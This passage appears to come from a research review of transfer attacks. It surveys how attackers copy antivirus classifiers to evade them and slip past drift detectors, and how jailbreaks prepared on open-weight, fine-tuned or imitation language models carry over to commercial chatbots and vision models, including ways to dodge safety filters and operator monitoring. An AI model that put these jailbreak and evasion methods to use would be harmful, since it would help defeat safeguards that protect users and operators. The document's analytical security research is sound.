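
A better explanation is that the products rely on fixed patterns. Suppose a product flags any file that contains a particular sequence of twelve bytes. A copy trained only on the product's verdicts might learn instead that files of a certain size and structure are usually malicious. The two rules could agree on almost all ordinary files. If an attacker changes a malicious file's size and structure, the copy may switch to "benign" while the product still finds the twelve bytes. Conversely, removing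 one of those bytes could make the product miss the file while the copy's output barely changes.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 such points in 93.26% of cases. A change that determines the product's verdict can therefore leave a million-byte program looking almost the same to the copied model. The size of an alteration was also a poor guide to its success, since the least successful attack program made by far the largest changes, averaging more than three times the size of the original file.

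A further test showed that a copy can agree with the original classifier on most ordinary files and still miss much of the altered malware. When the researchers withheld the information about deciding parts from their trained copies, average agreement on ordinary files fell from 97.43% to 89.79%, but the share of altered malware that the copies recognised fell from 89.86% to 55.95%. An attacker would find it much easier to fool these weakened copies, but many of the files that did so might not fool the original.

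The researchers needed about 67 queries per malware file to find the parts that determined a product's verdict. Their training set contained 100,478 malware files, which implies roughly 6.7 million queries per product if that average holds. Rigaki and Garcia had reached high agreement with fewer than 4,000, so learning what a product's verdicts depend on can take over a thousand times as many queries as imitating them. However, most of the products imposed no strict limit, and the researchers could run them on their own machines.

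The copies stayed useful despite ordinary updates to the products. Yang and colleagues retested seven of the products after seven months of updates and found that average agreement had fallen only from 97.53% to 95.94%. The success rate of the more effective attack fell by about 7 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest changing signatures faster and choosing randomly among several sets of patterns, but they did not test either defence.

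The 83.78% also overstates the danger to a computer in normal use. It covers only the scan before a file runs, and a product may still stop the program if it behaves suspiciously. The researchers checked 48 malware samples and found that between 81.25% and 91.67% still worked after being altered, depending on the attack. They do not report how many files in the main test both evaded a product and still worked.

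Other black-box results on antivirus products vary just as widely. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested 1,000 malware samples on each of five products, using the program that reached 20.87% in the study by Yang and colleagues. The program's success rate ranged from 11.29% to 70.63%. On the three products that appear in both studies, the program did worse on two and better on one when guided by the copies. The studies used different malware and were about two years apart, so the differences cannot be attributed to the copies alone.

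### Detectors that notice unusual files

Malware changes over time, so a classifier trained on old files gradually becomes less accurate. Some defenders therefore add a *drift detector*, a separate model that flags files unlike those in the training data for a person to examine. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested whether attacks built to fool a classifier would also get past the detector.

The attacker knew 10% of the target's training files and trained independent surrogates on them. The attacker then looked for a single change that would work on every malware file when added to its features. Against a classifier for Windows malware alone, 77.7% of the malware passed as benign under the smallest limit on the size of the change. Doubling the limit raised the figure to 97.6%, and tripling it to 100%. These rates are for altered feature values, which are easier to produce than working files.

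With a drift detector, a file also had to look less unusual than the 500 strangest of 6,212 recent files, because an analyst would inspect those 500. One of the two drift detectors measured how far a file was from typical examples of each class. Against this detector, the attack's success rate eventually fell as the changes to the malware grew. Large changes moved the malware across the classifier's decision boundary but also produced feature values unlike anything in the training data.

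The other drift detector measured distance from a decision boundary. Attacks prepared on an ordinary surrogate classifier did better against it, because a large change that pushed a file far into the benign side also made the file look typical. Another detector therefore helps most when it responds to something that the attack on the classifier does not already optimise. An attacker with a surrogate for only the classifier cannot test for this, so a larger change can succeed on the surrogate and still send the file to an analyst.

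## Open-weight language models as ready-made surrogates

An *open-weight* language model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. An attacker can use one to prepare a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, and then try the jailbreak on a company's chatbot. Because the attacker can compute gradients on the downloaded model, they can prepare the jailbreak without building a copy of the chatbot's model or sending it any queries.

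A chatbot is also harder to copy than a classifier, because it can answer one request in many ways. But a public model can serve as a surrogate without reproducing those answers, as long as it shares the weakness that the attack uses. A shared weakness is plausible because developers train large language models on similar text and teach them to refuse similar requests.

The attacker's prospects depend on how the public model is related to the target:

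- The public model may be unrelated to the target. The attack then works only if two separately trained models have the same weakness.
- The company may have built the target by *fine-tuning* the public model, that is, by training it further for its own purposes. The target then started from the very weights that the attacker has.
- The company may screen prompts or answers with a public *safety filter*, a separate classifier that blocks whatever breaks its usage policy. The attacker then has that part of the system itself and needs no substitute for it.

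### Text attacks prepared on an unrelated model

Most of the evidence concerns *adversarial suffixes*, nonsense-looking strings that an attacker adds to the end of a request. A program uses the public model's gradients to search for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known search of this kind in 2023 and ran it on Vicuna and Guanaco, two open-weight chatbots. Their suffixes worked more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1, as Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues report in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). Vicuna was not a fully independent surrogate, since its developers had trained it on a larger chatbot's answers. The next section covers how much such training helps the attack.

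In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 open models and found evidence against a belief many had drawn from these results, that one suffix would work on almost any model. They prepared suffixes on the same chatbots as Zou and colleagues, using 25 harmful requests. They measured the gain from a suffix as the share of requests a model answered harmfully, as judged by a public classifier called Llama Guard, minus the share it answered harmfully without any suffix. The average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β, though some suffixes worked on two other models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

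The developers of the three resistant models had used *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers were generally easier to attack. Preparing suffixes on the resistant models didn't help either, since suffixes made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed to transfer to the 13-billion version, and vice versa. But many of these suffixes barely worked on the model they were made for. Those made on the larger Llama 2 raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. The results therefore show low attack success but provide less evidence about the transfer rate, because few attacks succeeded on the surrogate.

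*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, October 2025) reports average success rates for two classes of attack prepared on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first uses gradients to choose a suffix for the prompt, and the second uses language models to write a readable prompt, judge the result and refine it. The researchers tried each attack 200 times on each model, with GPT-4 judging whether it had succeeded.

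| Model attacked | Gradient-guided suffixes | Prompts refined by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (the surrogate) | 9.00% | 3.00% |
| Phi-2 | 7.50% | 9.50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.50% | 7.50% |
| GPT-4 | 17.00% | 9.50% |
| Average of the three targets | 13.33% | 8.83% |

The figures for the three targets are attack success rates, because they cover all attempts, although Downey-Webb and colleagues call them transfer rates. Unlike Meade and colleagues, they did not subtract the requests that a model would have answered anyway. The 8.83% is particularly uncertain, because GPT-4's judgements of the refined prompts agreed with human ones only 60% of the time on average, and only 20% of the time for answers from GPT-3.5. For suffixes, the agreement was 92.5%. The 15.50% for suffixes on GPT-3.5 is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 0.50%.

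*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, by Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), found that success rates varied widely between targets, even for the same class of attack and the same surrogate. Over 520 requests, adversarial suffixes prepared on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 1.4% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, 27.2% on GPT-4 and 92.3% on Vicuna-13B. On a different set of 100 requests, the success rate on GPT-4 was 87.0%. Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which can overstate the success rate because a model can avoid such phrases and still say nothing harmful. For four other classes of attack on GPT-4, success fell by between 18% and 35% when GPT-4 also had to judge the answer harmful.

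Results on more recent targets are no more regular. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, February 2026), a paper mainly about a defence, tested suffixes from a search designed for transfer. With GPT-4o as the judge, success rates ranged from 2% to 48% on four other open models and from 1% to 22% on three closed ones. Suffixes prepared on Llama-3-8B worked on 20% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while those prepared on Vicuna-13B worked on 1%.

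Part of the variation comes from the direction of transfer. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that conversational attacks developed on smaller or different open models worked much less well on the largest open model, and therefore recommends large open models as surrogates. Cai and colleagues studied transfer from large models to small ones. They prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests on three open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and tried them on six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. They used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers.

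Their "transferability rate" is the share of the small model's answers to a request that were unsafe, counted as zero if the large model's answer was safe, and averaged over all requests. If a jailbreak worked on the large model for half the requests, and on the small model for half of those, this rate would be 25%, while the transfer rate as defined in this report would be 50%. The rates varied with the attack and the pair of models, and collecting more answers from the small model changed them little.

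Cai and colleagues used this partial transfer as a defence. A small model drafts 20 answers to each incoming prompt, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe. This lowered the share of missed attacks by 32.4% on average compared with a filter that reads only the prompt. However, they compared jailbreaks with harmless questions rather than with the same harmful requests in plain form. A small model with little safety training might answer the plain requests too, so some of the unsafe drafts may not be due to transfer.

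### Overfitting and the refusal direction

Lin and colleagues attribute failed transfer to overfitting. The search adjusts a long suffix to the exact weights of the surrogate, and the effect disappears on other weights. They measured how much each part of a prompt contributes to a model's interpretation of the user's intent by deleting that part and recording how the model's prediction changes. In one example, a suffix accounted for 63% of the total on the surrogate, reducing the share of the words that made the request harmful. On the larger model from the same family, it accounted for only 35%, and the model refused. Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share on the surrogate to 40%, so the effect depended on the exact order of the words.

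They then designed an attack that replaces ordinary words in the request instead of adding a long string. They prepared it on BERT, which cannot hold a conversation, and it succeeded against GPT-4 on 97.7% of requests by the refusal-phrase count and on 63.6% when GPT-4 also judged the answers. This supports the overfitting explanation, although the new attack differs from a suffix in several ways at once.

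Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because a suffix made on one Llama 2 model worked worst on its sibling, the target whose weights were closest to the surrogate's. The target's own resistance matters at least as much, as Demontis and colleagues found for image classifiers.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), looks for that resistance inside the model. While a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. Earlier researchers had found that the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a *refusal direction*:

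*v* = (mean activations on harmful requests) − (mean activations on harmless requests)

Adding *v* to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. Ball and colleagues use it to measure how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal. If *a* stands for the activations on the plain request and *a*′ for those with the suffix attached, the *suffix push* is:

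push = *a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*

Researchers prepared 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. Llama-3-70B judged the answers and agreed with people in 98.65% of the cases that people checked. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less.

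Most of this evidence concerns suffixes that carry over from one request to another on a single model. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between only one pair of models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 were more likely to work on Qwen 2.5 if they had a larger push there, but too few suffixes transferred in the other direction to show any pattern. They also found some evidence that a larger push causes suffixes to carry over between requests. When they changed the search to reward a larger push on Llama 3.2, success across requests rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best setting, though the strongest rewards lowered it.

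The two explanations are compatible. A suffix has to move the target away from refusal, and one that overfits the surrogate may work only on the surrogate. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes transfer to similarity in how models represent their inputs. If that is right, an attacker could improve a surrogate by making it represent prompts more like the target does, which they could try to do by distilling the target.

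### Image attacks with different goals

Many chatbots also accept pictures. In these *vision-language models*, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model processes together with the user's text. Pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts, so image attacks might seem likely to transfer better than text attacks.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether image jailbreaks made on one model work on others. It tested attacks on more than 40 open models. The researchers searched for single images that would make a model answer many different harmful requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps of the search, but almost none worked on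 any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Images that jailbroke eight models at once still failed on a ninth. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

Later papers report much higher success against proprietary models, but most of them study attacks with a different goal. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the attacker alters a picture and its caption so that a model misjudges whether the two match. An existing attack prepared on a small open model succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models and 33% to 47% on two small GPT-5 models. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), the attacker alters images so that an AI agent ignores a price limit. The attack succeeded against GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time when prepared on one surrogate and 41% to 45% when prepared on several, though the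 paper describes these values as rounded and only descriptive.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tries to make a model mistake one picture for another, using 1,000 pairs of pictures. On Claude Opus 4.6, it reports beating the best earlier method by 12.3 percentage points. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also improves on earlier methods, but notes that direct transfer to commercial models works less well than transfer between open ones, because the surrogate differs more from the target.

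To make a model misread a picture, an attacker only has to change what the image encoder passes to the language model, which can then behave exactly as its developer intended while working from false information. Many encoders resemble CLIP, which is public. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports success rates of 82% on a CLIP encoder and 39% to 52% on three others. A jailbreak image must also make the language model write a harmful answer against its safety training, and Schaeffer and colleagues further required one image to work for many requests. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two attacks' results, and they make a misread picture more like a misread traffic sign than a jailbreak.

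The difference in goals cannot explain the jailbreaks of Gemini reported in *Defense-to-Attack* (2025). Attacks prepared on three open vision-language models succeeded on 36% to 58% of harmful requests, compared with 1% to 5% for the plain attack. On any one set of requests, the choice of surrogate changed the success rate by at most about 7 percentage points. This suggests that the attack relies little on features specific to one surrogate, whereas the images of Schaeffer and colleagues relied on them almost entirely.

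| Work | What the attack must achieve | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Harmful answers to many requests from one image | Other open models | Little or none |
| *Defense-to-Attack* | Harmful answers | Gemini | 36% to 58% |
| *On Success and Simplicity* | A wrong judgement on whether picture and caption match | Small GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models | 33% to 69% |
| *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* | An agent that disregards a price limit | GPT-4o | 13% to 45% |

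A public model can also mislead an attacker about which class of attack to choose, as happened with malware. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested fifteen models with the same set of image-and-text attacks. The class that worked best on almost all of them largely failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those two models were particularly vulnerable to another class, which was less effective on the open models.

### A public base model and its private derivative

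*One Leak Away* (2025) argues that an exposed base model raises the risk of jailbreaks for the models derived from it. It assumes an attacker who has the base model's weights and knows that the target was derived from it. According to the paper, fine-tuning usually leaves much of the base model's internal representation intact, so an attack developed on the base model should still work on the fine-tuned one.

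Schaeffer and colleagues found that this kind of closeness helps image attacks transfer, but only between models that differ very little. They started several models from identical weights and trained some of them on additional data. Images prepared on the model without the extra data raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model used to prepare them. After one model had trained three times as long, an image made on its earlier version scored about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. Splitting the training into two stages instead of one stopped transfer completely.

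An attacker who has more than one model closely related to the target can do much better. Images prepared on eight near-identical models at once scored close to the maximum on most targets, but still not on the one trained in two stages. Outsiders will seldom have eight such models unless a developer publishes many versions.

Snare, a defence by Du and colleagues, uses fine-tuning to make a model differ from its public base. It adds a small set of trained weights to an otherwise unchanged model. These weights steer any program that searches for a suffix towards 100 rare strings. The search then either gets stuck or produces a suffix containing one of these strings, which the operator can recognise.

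One study tested three open models with and without added weights meant to defend them, using a suffix search designed for transfer. Suffixes prepared and tried on the undefended models succeeded on 38% to 89% of requests. When suffixes from the undefended models were tried on the defended versions, success fell to zero for all three. Suffixes prepared on the defended versions also transferred poorly to the undefended models. An attacker may therefore gain very little from knowing which public model a company started from.

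Du and colleagues attribute this result to the fine-tuning, but every fine-tuned model in the comparison also had the traps. Without a model fine-tuned for some ordinary purpose, the experiment can't show whether the fine-tuning or the traps broke the transfer, so it does not contradict *One Leak Away*.

Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as a failure if its suffix contains a trap string, even when the model gave a harmful answer. This also lowers the success rates they report for attackers who have the defended model. The search designed for transfer produced 91 harmful answers from the defended models, but its reported success rate is zero because all 91 suffixes contained trap strings. Across five attacks, 124 jailbreaks worked, apparently out of 1,500 attempts, or about 8%. The rate was 53% without the defence, and Du and colleagues report 1% with it. The 1% figure applies only if the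 operator checks for trap strings and blocks the prompts that contain them.

Publishing the defended model would not reliably stop attackers from using it as a surrogate to attack other models. Suffixes from the defended Llama-3-8B worked on other open models 8% of the time on average, compared with 20.75% for suffixes from the original. For Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the average rose from 10% with the original to 14.5% with the defended model. Snare also covers only attacks that search for a suffix step by step, not readable prompts that persuade or deceive the model.

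### A public filter inside the target system

A safety filter can stop a jailbreak that would have worked on the language model behind it. But if the filter is public, the attacker can run a private copy and discard every attempt it would block. Lin and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter, in front of Llama-2-13B-Chat. Their word-replacement attack succeeded on 100% of requests without the filter and on 11.2% with it. When they included the filter in the attack's search, success rose to 60.7%.

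The surrogate for the language model was BERT throughout, so the gain came from having the filter. The attacker already had the exact classifier that the target used, so no copy could have provided more. The result comes from a single target. It also relies on the refusal-phrase count, so the share of truly harmful answers was probably lower. Still, a company that deploys a public filter unchanged saves the attacker the work of copying it. If the filter is private, the attacker must first build a substitute from the filter's answers or, as some researchers have tried, from the weights of a related language model.

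## Jailbreaks prepared on imitation language models

If jailbreaks made on a public model fail on a company's chatbot, the attacker can try to make the public model more like the chatbot. The attacker sends prompts to the chatbot, collects its answers and fine-tunes the public model on them. The result is an *imitation language model*.

Fine-tuning can also help the attacker regardless of the target, because it tends to weaken a public model's own safety training, which makes jailbreaks easier to find on that model. An experimenter can separate this effect from that of imitating the target by fine-tuning a second surrogate in the same way on another model's answers, but few published experiments do this. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the combination of several attack techniques as a research gap.

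### The Vicuna hypothesis

The idea that imitation helps jailbreaks transfer goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023). Zou and colleagues found that their adversarial suffixes worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. They suggested that this was partly because they had prepared the suffixes on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and had no comparable imitation of Claude 2. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer better between a model and its distilled version than between independent models. Claude 2 might also have been more robust. They proposed distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way to see whether the attacks would succeed more often.

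Their own results only partly support the hypothesis. The table gives success rates over 388 harmful requests for the better of two suffixes prepared on Vicuna alone.

| Target | Plain request | Request with suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The low rates for the Claude models fit the hypothesis. But the suffixes worked about as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and almost as well on Google's PaLM 2, even though Zou and colleagues describe Vicuna's training data as GPT-3.5's answers. The PaLM 2 rate is somewhat inflated because they gave that model eight chances to answer each request. They also raised success on Claude 1 to 37.6% by preparing a suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco together. An attacker can therefore raise the success rate a great deal by choosing better public models,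 without querying the target.

The same researchers prepared suffixes on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers. These suffixes transferred better than those from the other surrogates, but the result is an average over several black-box targets, so it does not show whether imitating Claude helped against Claude itself.

### A copy with a single skill

In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and used the copy to attack the original, though not with a jailbreak. They had ChatGPT answer questions about short passages from a public reading-comprehension dataset. Collecting 83,335 usable answers took 48 hours and cost $50. They then trained RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model, on most of these answers. The copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. They also trained models on the dataset's correct answers instead of ChatGPT's,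 and these agreed with ChatGPT less often, by up to about 10 percentage points.

The attack adds a false sentence to a passage to mislead the model. In one example, the passage reports a research centre's prediction about the Amazon forest, and the added sentence credits an invented company with a similar prediction about an invented forest. When asked who had made the prediction about the Amazon, both ChatGPT and the copy named the company.

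This kind of attack already succeeded against ChatGPT 26% of the time without using the copy. Birch and colleagues then generated more varied sentences, kept the examples that worked best on the copy, and sent those to ChatGPT. Success rose by 11 percentage points on ChatGPT, to about 37%, and by 26 points on the copy.

Attack success also rose by about 27 points on a baseline model that had not learned from ChatGPT's answers, so the selected examples seem to exploit weaknesses common to models trained for this task. An attacker might have gained the same 11 points by selecting examples on the independent surrogate, but the researchers did not try this. The copy would also be little use for a jailbreak, since it can only answer questions about a passage and has no safety training to overcome.

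### Training on requests close to the harmful ones

In *LoFT*, Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prepared jailbreaks on copied models. They reasoned that a search for a suffix only explores prompts close to the harmful request, so a surrogate needs to resemble the target only on those prompts. They had a commercial model write variants of 25 harmful requests, with a few words changed in each, and then answer the variants. They discarded refusals and fine-tuned two Vicuna models on the remaining answers.

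They report that this raised attack success by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and 0.5 on Claude. People judged whether each answer was relevant and harmful. However, each of these gains came from a surrogate trained on answers from a model other than the target.

| Surrogate fine-tuned on answers from | Success on ChatGPT | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further model | 4.87% | 1.28% | 0.00% |
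| ChatGPT | 14.60% | 2.80% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4 | 3.38% | 1.03% | 0.52% |
| Claude | 43.60% | 8.72% | 0.00% |

When the surrogate learned from the target's own answers, success rose by about 10 points on ChatGPT, fell slightly on GPT-4 and stayed at zero on Claude. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded three times as often when the surrogate was trained on Claude's answers as when it was trained on ChatGPT's, even though the Claude-trained surrogate learned from less than half as many examples. This suggests that something other than copying the target made the attacks succeed.

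Shah and colleagues suggest that Claude wrote variants closer to the original harmful requests, which made its data more useful. If so, the choice of training prompts matters more than which model answers them. Even the 0.5-point gain on Claude is doubtful. According to the same table, all of Claude's answers to those prompts contained a refusal phrase, so the one or two successes were either harmful answers that included such a phrase or mistakes.

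The gain on ChatGPT also depends on a weak starting point. The untuned pair of Vicuna models had a success rate of 4.87%, but an untuned group of two Vicuna and two Guanaco models reached 20.76%, more than the pair trained on ChatGPT's answers. Fine-tuning the group on Claude's data raised its success rate to 35.64%, a gain of 15 points instead of 39. The pair was also not an independent surrogate, since Vicuna had already learned from an early version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT considerably since then, and Shah and colleagues cite such updates as one reason large imitation models soon go out of date.

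The success rate in these experiments also depends heavily on how success is defined. Suffixes from the surrogate trained on GPT-4's answers got GPT-4 to reply without a refusal phrase 89.7% of the time, compared with 36.9% for suffixes from the untuned surrogate. But only about 1% of attempts produced the harmful information. Most of the replies were about football, because the suffix happened to contain that word.

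### Training on harmless answers only

The variants used in *LoFT* resemble harmful requests, and Claude gave usable answers to only 18% of its own variants. An operator who looks for accounts with many refusals could therefore notice the copying before the attack begins. In *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, Mu, He and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid detection by training the surrogate almost entirely on ordinary instructions, such as a request for an apple pie recipe.

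They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the target's answers to 20,000 instructions, of which a safety filter flagged only 0.4% as harmful. They then used this surrogate to prepare jailbreaks with two existing methods, one that searches for a suffix and one that gradually modifies jailbreak prompts written by people. They made three attempts per harmful request and counted a success if Llama Guard 3 classified at least one answer as harmful. The first test set contained 50 requests, and the second contained 60 that were more specific and realistic.

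| Target and test set | Suffix, original surrogate | Suffix, imitation | Modified prompt, original surrogate | Modified prompt, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 requests | 0% | 92% | 32% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 60 requests | 0% | 52% | 17% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini, 50 requests | 0% | 2% | 30% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini, 60 requests | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

Imitation helped a lot against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model. Against GPT-4o mini, it helped only with modified prompts on the easier test set. On the more realistic set, imitating GPT-4o mini added at most 2 percentage points.

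The 92% rate is less reliable than it looks. Each suffix had to work for all requests, so the rate depends on only three suffixes, and the researchers had apparently used half of the 50 requests to find those suffixes. The rate was 52% when they counted answers without a refusal phrase instead of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful. They did not have people check which count was more accurate.

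A further experiment helps separate the effect of imitation from the general effects of fine-tuning. It tested suffixes against GPT-3.5 Turbo with the set of 50 requests. One version of the surrogate was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the public collection that had supplied the instructions, apparently with its own answers instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned on | Success on the surrogate | Success on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
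|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Alpaca's answers | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers | 100% | 92% |
| Four other models | GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers | 96% to 100% | 0% |

The original surrogate resisted every suffix, so there was no successful attack to transfer. Fine-tuning on either set of answers removed this resistance. Fine-tuning on the answers that did not come from GPT-3.5 Turbo raised success on the target from 0% to 50%, so more than half of the total gain may not be due to imitation. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers instead added another 42 points. That is a large effect, but with three suffixes per surrogate, it could partly be due to chance.

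The four other starting models included Vicuna, itself an imitation of ChatGPT. Jailbreaks made on the imitations built from these four models almost always worked on those imitations but never on the target. Training a model to imitate a chatbot is therefore not enough to make jailbreaks transfer to the chatbot, and the starting model can matter more than the answers it learns from.

The suffixes' success also depended on the training method. Mu and colleagues trained another 
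surrogate by preference optimisation, which taught it to prefer GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to its own. With the same 20,000 instructions, suffixes from this surrogate succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 92% under the other method, while modified prompts still succeeded 80% of the time. The modified prompts are therefore more reliable evidence that fine-tuning helps, but the researchers do not report testing them with a surrogate trained on Alpaca's answers.

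In an appendix, they ran a test close to the one Zou and colleagues had proposed for Claude. They trained the surrogate on Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 1,000 harmless instructions and used it to prepare modified prompts. They combined these prompts with a feature that lets a customer write the opening of Claude's answer. Without a system message (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the attack's success rate rose from 38% with the original surrogate to 52% with the imitation. With the default system message, it rose from 6% to 26%. Training the surrogate to imitate Claude seems to have made the attack more successful, although any fine-tuning might have had the same effect.

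The researchers call their attack stealthy because Prompt Guard, a small public classifier that examines one prompt at a time, flagged few of its queries. Their most successful version had 3.1 flagged queries per harmful request, compared with 27.4 for a method that refines its prompts directly on the target. Prompt Guard flagged only about five of the attack's 20,000 assorted instructions, but an operator who compared all the prompts from one account might notice so many in a row.

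The attack could also be detected once it began. Prompt Guard flagged all three final prompts that contained suffixes, so an operator who used it to block prompts would have stopped the attack that reached 92%. It flagged about half of the modified prompts.

### Measuring how similarly two models represent prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a broader study to find out why jailbreaks transfer. Their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, has since been retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs, or about two million answers in all.

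A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The researchers call the average score of the ten answers the jailbreak's *strength* on that model, and the highest score its *success*. Using only one answer per input would have been unreliable, because for nearly one input in five, the scores of a single model's ten answers ranged from 0 to 1.

To compare two models, the researchers measured whether both treat the same prompts as alike. For each model, they:

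1. gave it 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, in a layer about four fifths of the way through the model;
2. found, for each prompt, the 100 other prompts with the closest activations;
3. collected all the resulting pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbours in a set *G*.

The similarity of models 1 and 2 is the number of pairs found in both sets divided by the number found in at least one:

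similarity = |*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂| / |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂|

The measure is 1 if both models give every prompt the same neighbours and 0 if they have none in common. If the models share *s* of the 100 neighbours on average, it equals *s* / (200 − *s*). Two models that arranged the prompts at random would share about one neighbour per prompt, which gives a similarity of 0.005. The measure uses only harmless prompts, so models cannot score as similar just because they refuse the same requests. An attacker cannot calculate it for a closed chatbot because it requires the chatbot's activations.

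Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They used the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen input that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 20 models form 380 pairs if each direction counts separately, and the researchers averaged the two directions.

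Prediction was never poor when two models were very similar. But some dissimilar pairs also had high AUROCs, so similarity does not seem to be necessary for transfer. The relationship between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Unlike a transfer rate, the AUROC can be high even if few jailbreaks work on the target, because it measures whether two models rank jailbreaks in a similar order.

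### Making a surrogate more similar to its target

These correlations cannot show that similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer. Two versions of Llama 3, for example, have the same developer and probably much the same training data and safety training. Any of these could make the models represent prompts similarly and also make them vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. In that case, increasing only the similarity might not help an attacker.

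Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity themselves. They fine-tuned a public model, the student, on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, then compared how well the student's jailbreaks transferred before and after. The target, the student's design and its original training stayed the same, so none of these can explain a change in transfer. This makes the experiment much stronger evidence than the correlation.

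To keep the student from losing its safety training, they added 5,120 of its own refusals to the training data. They never sent the target a harmful request. In each of the three distillations, the student and the target came from different families:

- Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B.
- Llama 3.2 3B learned from Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B.

In the third, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. By the formula above, the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two students gained between 0.10 and 0.12. These gains are substantial, since similarity between any two of the original 20 models rarely exceeded 0.5. Most of the increase came early in training, which suggests an attacker might need far fewer than 52,000 answers. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they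 were already closely related.

The researchers tested transfer in two ways. They first selected the inputs that worked well on the student from the fixed collection of 10,329, and averaged the success scores of those inputs on the target. This average rose during all three distillations. The inputs did not change, so the imitation helped the researchers pick out which known jailbreaks would work on the target.

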